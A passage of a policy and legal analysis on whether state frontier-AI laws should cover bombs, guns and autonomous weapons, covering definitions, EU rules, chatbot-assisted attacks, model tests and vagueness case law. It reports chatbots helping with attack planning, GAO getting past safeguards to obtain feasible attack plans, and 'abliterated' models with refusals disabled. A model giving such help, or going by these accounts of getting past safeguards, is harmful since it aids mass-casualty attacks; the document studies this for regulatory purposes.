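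After the Boston bombing, the arms researcher Siemon Wezeman complained that the official US term "weapons of mass destruction" would more or less cover "every type of slightly larger explosive weapon", although most people meant only CBRN weapons (Inter Press Service, *U.S. Accused of Politicising Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2013). The Pentagon later dropped explosives from its definition. The newer version, quoted in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019), covers only CBRN weapons capable of great destruction or mass casualties.

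This problem would be less serious under state AI laws because they have a casualty threshold. A grenade would matter only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. But if the laws used a broad weapon term, developers would still have to decide which kinds of help with which weapons could lead to harm on that scale. The Pentagon's experience is also a good reason to avoid the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" in an amendment about bombs.

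**The US Munitions List** identifies the military goods and services whose export the State Department controls. It could serve as a detailed, ready-made definition of weapons, but it describes what the defence industry sells abroad, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker might use in the United States. It includes body armour, training equipment, military electronics and spacecraft, along with chemical and biological agents that state AI laws already cover. It leaves out many civilian firearms, which the federal government moved to a separate Commerce Department list in 2020. An amendment that adopted the list would focus the law on the munitions contractor.

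**Autonomous weapons.** The obvious source for a definition is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, covered any weapon that, after activation, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), introduced in June, uses nearly the same definition but drops the word "human".

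S. 4656 does not define "operator". If a frontier model were directing a swarm of drones, a company might argue that the model was the operator and that the drones were therefore not autonomous. The argument seems weak, but a state could rule it out by writing "person", as the illustrative text does.

The definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on how someone used it. A drone that can pick its own targets is autonomous even when a pilot chooses the target. S. 4656 also counts weapons that a human supervises and can stop. It has a separate category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are meant to attack only single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This category includes homing missiles that need no guidance after launch, if an operator chose the target.

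That distinction makes it unclear whether the autonomous-weapons text covers the drone case. Suppose the attackers choose a festival crowd and the software picks out individuals within it. On one reading, the attackers selected a specific target group, so the drones were only semi-autonomous and the text does not cover the attack. A legislature that wants to cover this attack should specify that choosing a crowd or a place does not count as selecting a target.

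A state law could instead adopt the wider scope of the 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. That scope would clearly include the drone, but it would also include many ordinary missiles.

Definitions in this field are also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) says that people routinely confuse the Pentagon's categories with one another. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year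 after that. A state that wants a stable definition should copy the wording it prefers into its own law, because a cross-reference to the directive could go out of date within a year.

CSIS also argues that the definition should extend beyond drones and missiles to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If a state adopted that definition, a model that wrote such software would count as helping to create a weapon, even if it had no part in controlling a drone. This would make the autonomous-weapons text much broader, and most of the added cases would involve military contractors rather than criminals.

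### The European alternative: a duty to look for other risks

The European Union has tried a different way of keeping a list open. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models.

The Code names four risks that those developers must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It does not name conventional weapons. But developers must also follow a structured process to look for other "systemic" risks, considering dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must then analyse each one they find and decide whether it is acceptable, as they do for the four named risks.

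A model that could give expert help with bombings might well pose a risk to public security, but that risk would not automatically count as systemic under the AI Act. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely. If a much weaker model could give the same help, a developer could argue that the risk is not systemic. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would help with the munitions case.

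SB 1047 attached its clause to a ban on releasing dangerous models, whereas the EU's search duty is mostly about process. The developer has to search properly, record what it finds and deal with it, so a company that searched carefully and still missed a danger would have a good defence.

There is little public evidence of how well this works. Developers send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office, and the Code requires them to publish summaries only where necessary. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of these models only since August 2, 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the search has led any company to add conventional weapons to its assessments, or whether companies concentrate on the four named risks and treat the rest as a formality. The second outcome would not be surprising, because it is much easier for regulators to check work on a named risk than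 to check whether a company has looked hard enough for an unnamed one.

Still, the duty is evidence that large developers can accept an open-ended category in some form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A similar duty in California would probably add little work for the companies that signed.

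States could borrow the idea without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. A legislature could add an eleventh subject to the ten that a large developer's framework must address. The framework would then have to describe how the developer looks for other ways its model could contribute to harm above the existing thresholds and what it does when it finds one, and the developer would have to follow that process.

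This would be the mildest way to widen the laws, but the rules on incident reports, false statements and whistleblowers would still depend on the closed list. A company could find that its model was dangerously good at helping bombers, record this under its framework, and still have no duty to report a bombing to the state.

### Letting an agency add to the list

A legislature could let a state agency add categories by rule when the evidence justifies it, instead of choosing the wording now. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, and it sees confidential reports that legislators may not see.

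Past bills offer some precedent for letting state officials update which models and companies a law covers, but not for letting them add new kinds of harm. SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency update the computing threshold for covered models, subject to approval by the Board of Frontier Models. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final version allows only recommendations. Since California's legislators became more cautious about delegating even the simpler question of company size, they may also resist delegating the list of harms.

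There are bolder examples at the federal level. The last category of the US Munitions List lets the State Department control an item that no other category covers, until officials can amend the list. S. 4656, a Senate bill, would require extra checks on several named military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, and would let the secretary of defense add any other use that presents a material risk of death, serious injury or other specified harms. But the secretary would mostly set rules for the Pentagon's own use of AI. Giving a regulator the same freedom to impose duties on private companies is more controversial.

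California's closest precedent is Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure that requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm. State officials add chemicals as evidence appears, and businesses have a year after each listing before they must give warnings. The list has grown to about 900 chemicals, and critics complain that the warnings are so common that people ignore them. If an AI regulator added categories freely, people could come to ignore safety reports too. But the one-year delay would be worth copying, because developers need time to design tests for a new danger.

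State constitutions also limit how much policymaking a legislature can delegate to an agency. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's smoking rules because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. California's courts require the legislature to settle fundamental policy questions itself and to give the agency an adequate standard. Illinois's courts expect the statute to identify the harm the agency is meant to prevent. A power to add "other grave harms" with no further standard would be vulnerable under all three approaches.

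A narrower power would be safer. The statute could fix the casualty and damage thresholds and let the agency add a type of assistance only after publishing evidence that frontier models give meaningful uplift with it and inviting public comment. The new category could expire after two or three years unless the legislature confirmed it. The agency would then have to show that a danger exists before any developer had to assess it, whereas under a catch-all each developer would have to work out alone whether the danger exists.

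However, three agencies could produce three different lists. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, New York's to an office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's to its emergency management agency. These agencies might well disagree about whether to add explosives or drones. Developers value the current definition partly because it is the same in all three states.

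New York is the most likely place for such an experiment, because its office already has a general power to make rules and the Illinois act appears to have no equivalent. The office might not need to change the definition. It could try to use its power over reporting requirements to ask developers what they know about their models' ability to help with conventional weapons. But the New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026) ties that power to the law's underlying purpose. A developer would have a serious argument after *Boreali* that this purpose is to address catastrophic risk, which the legislature defined without including conventional weapons.

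## Incidents and tests: do models add to the danger from conventional weapons?

Single attacks with bombs or guns have killed or injured far more than 50 people. Since 2025, several attackers have consulted chatbots while planning, but it is much less clear whether the chatbots made those attacks more likely or worse. Investigators have published some of what the attackers asked but very little about what difference the answers made. The best-known tests show that models can be made to help with attack plans, but they don't measure how much that help adds to what a person could do alone.

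### How severe conventional attacks can be

| Attack | Weapon | Killed | Injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Truck bomb | 168 | 853 | Yes, on deaths alone |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Firearms | 58 | More than 700 | Yes, on deaths alone |
| Manchester, 2017 | Suicide bomb | 22 | More than 1,000 | Yes, if at least 29 of the injuries were serious |
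| New Orleans, 2025 | Truck driven into a crowd | 14 | 57 | Yes, if at least 37 of the injuries were serious |

The Oklahoma City figures come from the Office for Victims of Crime's *Bombing of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building*. Its death toll includes a volunteer nurse killed by falling debris during the rescue. The figures for the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, in which one man fired into a concert crowd for just over ten minutes, come from the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department (2018). The Manchester figures come from Greater Manchester Police's *Statement in response to Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume Two Report* (2022), and the New Orleans figures come from an account by The Black Vault, a website that archives government documents.

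Oklahoma City and Las Vegas clearly pass the casualty threshold in the three state laws. Manchester almost certainly does too, since only 29 of the roughly one thousand people injured would need to have been seriously hurt. New Orleans is a closer call and could depend on what counts as a serious injury. Counts of the injured also vary, with both 680 and 853 commonly given for Oklahoma City.

Few conventional attacks would reach the other threshold, $1 billion in property damage. The Oklahoma City bomb damaged or destroyed more than 300 buildings besides its target, at an estimated cost of $652 million, or roughly $1.4 billion at today's prices. A bomb of that size would only just qualify today, and only because of inflation, so most attacks that qualify will do so because of the people they hurt. Attacks on infrastructure may be an exception.

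These figures show that conventional weapons can cause harm on the scale the laws are concerned with, but not whether AI adds to the danger. The attacks in Oklahoma City, Las Vegas and Manchester all took place years before ChatGPT existed. People who want the laws to cover conventional weapons can point out that small groups, or even one man, carried out these attacks without a laboratory or rare materials, while opponents can point out that the attackers didn't need AI.

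### Attackers who consulted chatbots

To show that a model contributed to an attack, investigators would need to know what the attacker asked, what the model answered, whether the attacker already knew the information or could easily have found it elsewhere, and whether the answer changed what he did. So far they have mostly established what the attacker asked.

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to look into how much explosive he would need, where to buy some of the materials, and how to get a phone without identifying himself. McMahill called this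 a "game changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device.

The police had good evidence of what Livelsberger asked because they recovered his chat history from one of his phones, according to The Black Vault's summary of their after-action report. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT's answers contained information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. The police do not appear to have established whether any answer improved the device. Livelsberger had years of military training, so his case is a poor example of a model enabling a novice to build a bomb. When McMahill spoke, officials did not yet know what had set off the explosion, but thought the flash from Livelsberger's gun might have done it.

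The attack used a crude device that caused seven minor injuries and left the hotel almost untouched, according to *Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound* (Copp, Durkin Richer and colleagues, 2025). The police report counted six people injured but concluded that the attack could have caused mass casualties, according to *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025). The state laws are about risk, so the potential harm matters as well as the actual harm.

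A fuller account may never appear, because the Defense Department classified Livelsberger's manifesto eight days after the explosion, which ended the local investigation. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reported that experts disagreed at the time about how worrying ChatGPT's role was. The public evidence since then does not settle the matter.

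The second case is the car bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025. The bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, killed himself, injured several other people and destroyed the building. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an unnamed AI chat application showing that Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions. It does not include the application's responses or say whether Bartkus used them.

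Bartkus may also have learned what he knew from Daniel Park. Prosecutors alleged that Park, who shared Bartkus's extreme views, shipped him about 180 pounds of an explosive precursor and then stayed with him for two weeks, during which they ran "experiments" in the garage. Bartkus consulted the chatbot three days before Park arrived and almost four months before the bombing. The Associated Press' *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* also describes handwritten notes that belonged to Park. On this evidence, the bombing depended much more on Park than on the chatbot. Park later died in federal custody, as the Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7 reported, so no trial will test the allegations or show what the chatbot told Bartkus.

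Evidence from outside the United States is more suggestive but less official. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion near New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. The finding comes from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, not from a court or police force. If correct, it shows that people involved in a lethal attack had asked a model about bombs, but not that they needed its help.

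The most direct claim that chatbots improve attackers' weapons comes from a Cambridge University project based on interviews with militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, summarises its findings. The militants said they used chatbots a lot, including to make their explosive devices more powerful and to improve their tactics. Jihadist groups were also giving their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI. Unlike a search history, the interviews include users' own reports that the help was useful. But militants may exaggerate, and a group with years of experience and its own supply lines may get more out of a model than a lone attacker in California would, because it can build and test what the model suggests.

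ICCT has also identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. In one recent case, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it, but most details are still secret.

A rise in the number of such plots would be weak evidence of uplift, because chatbots have become an ordinary way to look things up and more plotters will use them, just as earlier ones used search engines. News coverage can also suggest a link before the evidence supports one. In November 2026, after police raided the apartment of a "doomsday prepper" and evacuated 80 nearby properties, Talker News published *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026). Answering that question would take the chat logs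 and someone able to judge what the man could have done without ChatGPT.

The records do show that attackers want this kind of help, and that they ask about more than explosives. Livelsberger's question about the phone concerned avoiding detection, and a developer that tested only its model's knowledge of explosives would miss questions like this.

### What the tests have measured

Tests can compare people who have a model with people who don't, which criminal investigations can't do. Researchers and AI companies have run such trials for biological weapons. Typically, volunteers work on part of the problem, some with a model and some with only the internet, and experts grade the results. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the model's uplift. The main public tests on conventional weapons have used other methods.

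The most important test is in *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of the US Congress, released on November 18, 2026. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO then picked the four most used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned each to a scenario. GAO identifies the platforms in its results only by letter, so readers cannot tell which platform produced which result.

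All four produced a plan, each in under 12 hours. Two of the plans gave information for building and detonating a vehicle bomb. The other two were for attacks on the grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The plans covered targets, locations, timing and methods. Both bomb plans named a place in a major American city and an exact date and time.

GAO judged the plans feasible based on research, surveillance and interviews with experts. That is a much better check than asking whether an answer sounds dangerous, but it still only assesses written plans. Many real plots fail when someone tries to buy the materials, build the device or keep the plan secret.

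Every platform's safeguards responded to GAO's prompts by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. GAO got past them with common techniques. The companies were therefore already trying to prevent this kind of misuse, but not well enough to stop a determined user.

The test has clear limits as a measure of uplift, though. GAO's summary describes no group that tried to write the same plans without a model. The closest it comes to a comparison is saying that the information "wasn't new" but that the platforms combined it into workable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". If that is right, the models save an attacker a lot of time. But the summary does not explain where the figure of weeks or months comes from, and GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Professional investigators may be better at this than most would-be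 attackers, or worse than an attacker who spends months on nothing else. Because it used only one scenario per platform, the test also cannot show how often an ordinary user would succeed.

A plan to attack the grid can seriously threaten the economy and still fall below both thresholds in the state laws. A blackout may cause huge losses without killing many people, and much of its cost is lost business, which may not count as damage to property.

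Other tests mostly measure whether a chatbot agrees to help. In one, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots for help with attacks such as school shootings and synagogue bombings, according to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, reports that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases. Claude also discouraged the user in 76 percent of its responses.

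Those numbers are alarming, particularly since the researchers were posing as children. But an answer can count as help without making an attack any more dangerous. Some of the answers contained information that a search engine or a map would give, and a chatbot that never refuses may still be unable to provide anything useful. Conversely, a model that refuses 99 percent of the time could greatly help someone who gets past its refusals, as GAO did.

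Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with prompts related to terrorism. According to ICCT, about a third of the models gave responses the testers considered helpful for terrorist activity. Judging whether answers are useful is better than counting refusals, but the testers did not measure what a person could have done without those answers.

System cards have this problem too. Companies commonly publish the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, including requests about violence and weapons. This share measures how the model behaves when its safeguards are on and the user asks openly, not how much the model knows, how well it can adapt a plan to a particular place, or how much either would help a novice. Companies can examine the subject without being legally required to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

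At a demonstration for members of Congress in 2026, officials from the Department of Homeland Security explained the difference between ordinary commercial models and "abliterated" ones, in which someone has disabled the mechanism that makes the model refuse. Researchers at NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre, had asked a model of each type to plan an attack on the Washington celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who attended, as saying that models without safeguards answered everything, including a question about nuclear weapons. This shows how important refusals are, but not that the answers would work, which is harder to judge than whether a model answered.

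There is even less evidence on autonomous weapons. GAO's drone plan comes closest, but its summary does not say that the drone would choose its own target. A useful test would measure how much a model helps someone with ordinary programming skills write targeting software. Frontier models are now very good at programming, which is a reason to expect some uplift, but tests of general programming ability don't measure that uplift.

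Researchers could properly test how much models help people plan bombings without anyone building a bomb. Two groups of novices could plan the same imaginary attack in the same number of hours, one with a frontier model and one with only a search engine, and bomb technicians could grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. A third group could use an older or smaller model, which would show how much of any improvement depends on having a frontier model. If all the groups scored about the same, lawmakers would have little reason to add conventional weapons to a law on frontier models. They would have a strong reason to add them if novices with the newest models wrote plans as good as an expert's.

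### The case for covering conventional weapons

Some officials have warned publicly about AI and conventional attacks. McMahill's "game changer" remark is one example. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), which covered GAO's findings, reported that Senator Maggie Hassan warned that bad actors could misuse AI. Neither official was addressing these definitions or proposing to amend a state law, so the case for an amendment has to be built from the evidence.

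One argument for covering conventional weapons is that people who set out to kill a crowd nearly always use bombs, guns or vehicles, because they can get them. A model that made such attacks slightly more likely to succeed could therefore lead to more deaths over the next few years than one that gave a lot of help with a weapon almost nobody tries to build. These attacks also need no special materials, so the authorities have fewer chances to notice and stop an attacker who has a good plan.

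The laws' own list strengthens this argument, because the weapons on it are not always the deadliest. In March 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. About a dozen people died and thousands sought treatment. The cult had money, chemists and its own production plant, yet its attack killed far fewer people than the Oklahoma City truck bomb did a month later. It is not obvious why a developer must assess the risk of a chemical attack that seriously injures 51 people but not the risk of a bombing that kills 168.

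Supporters can also argue that models lower the skill barrier. Many would-be attackers have failed because they misunderstood instructions, chose a poor target or gave up. A chatbot can correct misunderstandings, fit general information to a particular building and keep answering questions. GAO's finding that models turned existing information into specific plans within hours is the best public evidence for this argument. Plans that specific would also be harder to exclude as publicly available information. But there is no evidence that the plans help people who could not have made them alone.

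The final argument is that companies put their effort into what the law requires. Work that a developer must disclose gets staff, deadlines and outside attention, while other work is easier to cut when a release is running late. This is plausible, but the record is mixed. The leading companies were already prioritizing biological, chemical and cyber risks before any of the three laws existed, so the laws' lists may reflect those priorities more than they shape them. All four platforms in GAO's test also had safeguards against conventional attacks, which these laws didn't require.

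The companies have not had to publish an assessment of how well those safeguards work or what happens when they fail. Congress's investigators had to find that out covertly. An amendment would make large developers assess that risk themselves and publish a summary. Because the law relies mainly on disclosure, this is probably the best reason to widen the list. It requires only enough evidence to justify assessing the risk, not proof that models already provide uplift.

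### The case for a short list

But knowledge about explosives and firearms has been widely available for generations. OpenAI made this point about Las Vegas, and GAO found that the information was not new. Biological weapons are different because the need for expert knowledge is one of the main things that stops people from making them. For bombs, the harder parts may be getting the materials, avoiding attention and being willing to kill. The Palm Springs case fits this view, since Bartkus appears to have relied on another person for a large amount of precursor and perhaps for practical experience. Federal prosecutors could charge that person under existing terrorism law.

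This argument is strong for basic facts but weaker for planning. It would also be weaker if models became much better at giving step-by-step help, answering follow-up questions and spotting mistakes, because they would then replace a skilled accomplice as well as a book. Experiments could answer part of the question, so supporters of a short list should want the uplift test too.

Another argument, about the worst case, is that even a tiny increase in the risk of a pandemic can outweigh a large increase in the risk of bombings. Suppose AI help led to one extra attack on the scale of the Oklahoma City bombing every ten years, or about 17 deaths a year on average, and that an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people. A model that raised the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 600,000 would add the same number of expected deaths. These figures are invented, but changing them within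 reason leaves the result much the same. Unlike a bomb, a pathogen also keeps spreading after the attack.

That is a very good reason for companies to spend most of their effort on biology. It is a weaker reason for the list in the three laws, which also includes chemical and radiological weapons that cannot spread from person to person. The legislatures set the threshold at 50 people, far below the level of a pandemic. At that threshold, excluding conventional weapons because their worst case is less severe would also mean removing some weapons that are already on the list.

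Dual use is a further difficulty, because miners, demolition crews, farmers, hunters, novelists, police officers and soldiers all have legitimate questions about explosives, guns or drones. A company that had to publish its assessment of weapons risk might protect itself by making its models refuse more of those questions, though the laws would not require it to. Biology and chemistry have legitimate users too, but more people ask about guns and drones than about dangerous pathogens, so an imprecise filter would probably annoy or obstruct more of them. A developer could avoid some of these refusals by testing for detailed help with mass-casualty attacks instead of for any mention of a weapon.

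If someone can download a smaller model, disable its safeguards and get equally good help with a bomb, the extra risk from a frontier model may be small, and a law that covers only the largest models would cover the wrong ones. Covering only frontier models makes more sense for biological weapons, where the most capable models are more likely to make the difference. The demonstration for Congress is a reason to take the concern about smaller models seriously, but someone would have to compare the quality of answers from small and large models to know whether both help equally with bombs.

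Finally, a longer list of risks could make the testing less thorough. Companies have limited time to test before a release, and every added risk takes up some of it. If the new work were superficial, the reports would get longer without becoming much more informative, and attention might shift away from the risks that could kill millions. This would be a serious problem if the same few people did all the testing, but the overlap may be modest, because judging a bomb plot takes bomb technicians and police officers, not virologists. GAO's tests took less than 12 hours of work with each platform, plus the time to check the results. A controlled trial with volunteers would cost more, but a company could start with a test like GAO's and run a trial only if the model did well.

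## Court rulings on vague and open-ended clauses

A catch-all clause that kept the existing casualty and damage thresholds would probably survive a vagueness challenge. SB 1047's clause would be harder to defend, because it would leave companies to decide which other harms are "of comparable severity". A court could clarify that clause by narrowing it, but it might then no longer cover bombs and guns. An amendment that named conventional weapons would avoid most of these problems. Critics could still argue that it covers too much, but that is a separate and usually weaker legal objection.

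These are predictions. The closest precedents concern drug pipes, prison sentences, deportation and children's websites, and none involved a duty to assess a product's risks.

### What makes a law too vague

The Constitution bars the government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A law violates this rule, and is void for vagueness, if either ordinary people cannot tell what it requires or it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. The requirement of fair notice protects people who are trying to obey the law. The ban on arbitrary enforcement stops a legislature from passing a very general law and leaving police, prosecutors and judges to decide what it means.

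The main precedent on business regulation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and "roach clips" (holders for the end of a cannabis cigarette) along with records and jewellery, sued before the village had fined it. The justices admitted that the ordinance had ambiguities but upheld it because it clearly covered at least some of what the shop sold.

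Courts have explained why they tolerate more vagueness in some laws than in others. Businesses plan ahead, so courts expect them to read the rules and, where possible, ask the regulator what a rule means. A civil penalty does less damage than a prison sentence. A law with a scienter requirement, which punishes only people who knew what they were doing, is less likely to catch anyone by surprise. Courts are much stricter if a law might discourage people from using a constitutional right such as free speech, because people who are unsure what a law forbids tend to avoid lawful conduct too. Rice's law review article *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes these distinctions as "blunt categorizations".

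State frontier AI laws fit both the lenient and the strict categories. They regulate large companies that employ many lawyers, and the penalties are civil. But the laws also require companies to publish statements and penalise false ones, so a judge might treat them as regulating speech and demand clearer wording.

Calling a penalty "civil" does not guarantee a lenient vagueness test either. The village's fines were between $10 and $500, yet the U.S. Supreme Court thought a relatively strict test might be appropriate because of the stigma of being a licensed seller of drug paraphernalia. A company that the state accuses of hiding a catastrophic risk would also face stigma. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Justice Gorsuch on collateral consequences and due process* (2018) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch as writing that civil laws now regularly impose penalties "far more severe" than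 those in many criminal statutes. He was writing only for himself, but a company facing a $3 million penalty would surely cite him.

### The residual clause in Johnson

Opponents of a catch-all clause would probably first cite the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The case concerned a federal law that raised the sentence for illegally possessing a gun from a maximum of 10 years to a minimum of 15 if the person had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then ended with a catch-all, which lawyers call a residual clause, for any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury".

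Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to illegally possessing a gun. Prosecutors argued that one of his earlier convictions, for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, counted as a violent felony under the residual clause. The justices ruled that the clause was too vague to use against anyone.

Their reasoning depended on an unusual feature of the law, which required judges to picture the "ordinary case" of a crime and decide how dangerous that was, rather than look at what the person had done. For attempted burglary, one judge might picture an armed intruder fighting with a homeowner, while another might picture someone running away as soon as a light came on. The clause gave them no way to choose. It also did not specify how much risk was enough, and the listed crimes were little help, because burglary and extortion may or may not involve violence.

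The justices stressed that it was the combination of these two uncertainties that made the clause invalid. In four earlier attempts to interpret it, they had held that it covered attempted burglary and fleeing from police in a car, but not drunk driving or failing to report to prison, and they had used a different test nearly every time. Lower courts disagreed even about what question they were supposed to answer.

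Courts soon applied the ruling to similar laws. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a clause that the government was using to deport a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions. The government argued for a more lenient test because deportation is a civil matter, but four of the five justices in the majority concluded that deportation is severe enough to need the strict one. Justice Gorsuch, the fifth, saw no good reason to give people less notice in civil cases generally.

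A year later the court struck down another such clause by five votes to four, in a law on using guns during a "crime of violence" (Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Davis* (2019)). The government had tried to save the clause by asking judges to look at what the defendant actually did (National Association for Public Defense's *United States v. Davis*). The majority concluded that the law's wording did not allow this. That is encouraging for anyone drafting a new clause, because a legislature can choose wording that directs courts to the actual facts.

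### Does "comparable severity" have the same flaws?

SB 1047's clause looks a lot like the one in *Johnson*. Both put a general phrase after a short list, and the reader has to measure other things against that list, but the clauses differ in what the reader has to measure.

A developer assessing a frontier model can examine that particular model, its test results and records of how people use similar models, so it does not have to imagine a typical case. This matters because the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. Many criminal laws use such standards, and people often have to make judgements of degree.

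Before releasing a model, a developer would still have to imagine who might use it to attack a stadium, what the model would add and how many people might die. The justices objected to similar guesswork in *Johnson*, where judges had to imagine how an attempted burglary might unfold. But existing laws already require this kind of forecasting for chemical and biological weapons, so if forecasting alone made a law void, the current definition would be vulnerable too.

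The uncertainty about severity is a bigger problem, though it would be smaller in an amended SB 53 than it was in SB 1047, the 2024 bill, which left "mass casualties" undefined. The current laws have numerical thresholds for every item on the list, so courts would have a much clearer starting point for comparison than burglary or extortion.

It remains unclear how to compare different kinds of harm. In one of its earlier attempts to interpret the residual clause, the Supreme Court asked whether a crime was as risky as its "closest analog" on the list. That test worked for attempted burglary, which is close to burglary, but it was no help with drunk driving, which is not much like burglary, arson, extortion or a bombing.

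SB 1047's clause would likewise be clearest in the case that people worried about conventional weapons care about most, such as a bombing that kills 200 people. That bombing can be compared by death toll with a harm on the list, a chemical attack that kills 200 people. The list has no counterpart for a week-long blackout that kills nobody or a flood of forged documents that discredits an election.

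One clear case may not be enough to save a vague law. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a business challenging a law as written (a facial challenge) must show that the law is vague in all its applications, unless the law affects constitutionally protected conduct. But in *Johnson*, the Supreme Court noted that it had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though $1,000 for a pound of sugar would plainly be unreasonable. The two statements are hard to reconcile. A judge could follow *Hoffman Estates* for business regulation and *Johnson* for criminal law, but the statement in *Johnson* is not clearly limited to criminal law.

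Opponents might also object that the list in the AI laws is an odd mixture of weapons, unsupervised crimes and loss of control. In *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court compared the residual clause to a list of colours that includes navy blue and ends with other "shades of red". In *Dimaya*, however, the government argued that a similar clause was safe because no confusing list came before it, and the Court answered that the list "was not the culprit". A mixed list therefore does not by itself invalidate a clause, though it does not help anyone understand the words that follow.

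The catch-all with thresholds avoids the comparison. A developer would only have to ask whether a blackout could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, not whether it is as bad as a nerve gas attack. The thresholds don't set how likely the harm must be, so the developer would still have to rely on "foreseeable and material" for that. Those terms are matters of degree, but they are familiar and already apply to the whole list, so I would not expect a court to strike down the clause over them alone.

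### The 2026 ruling on California's design code for children

The most recent warning is *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided on March 12, 2026, by three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The case concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on how online services treat children. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had sued to block the law.

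Part of the act barred companies from using a child's personal information in a way they knew, or had "reason to know", was "materially detrimental" to the child's physical health, mental health or "well-being". Other parts allowed certain uses of data only if the company could show a compelling reason why the use was in "the best interests of children". The judges held that these provisions were probably too vague and kept them on hold while the case continued. They did the same for a limit on "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users.

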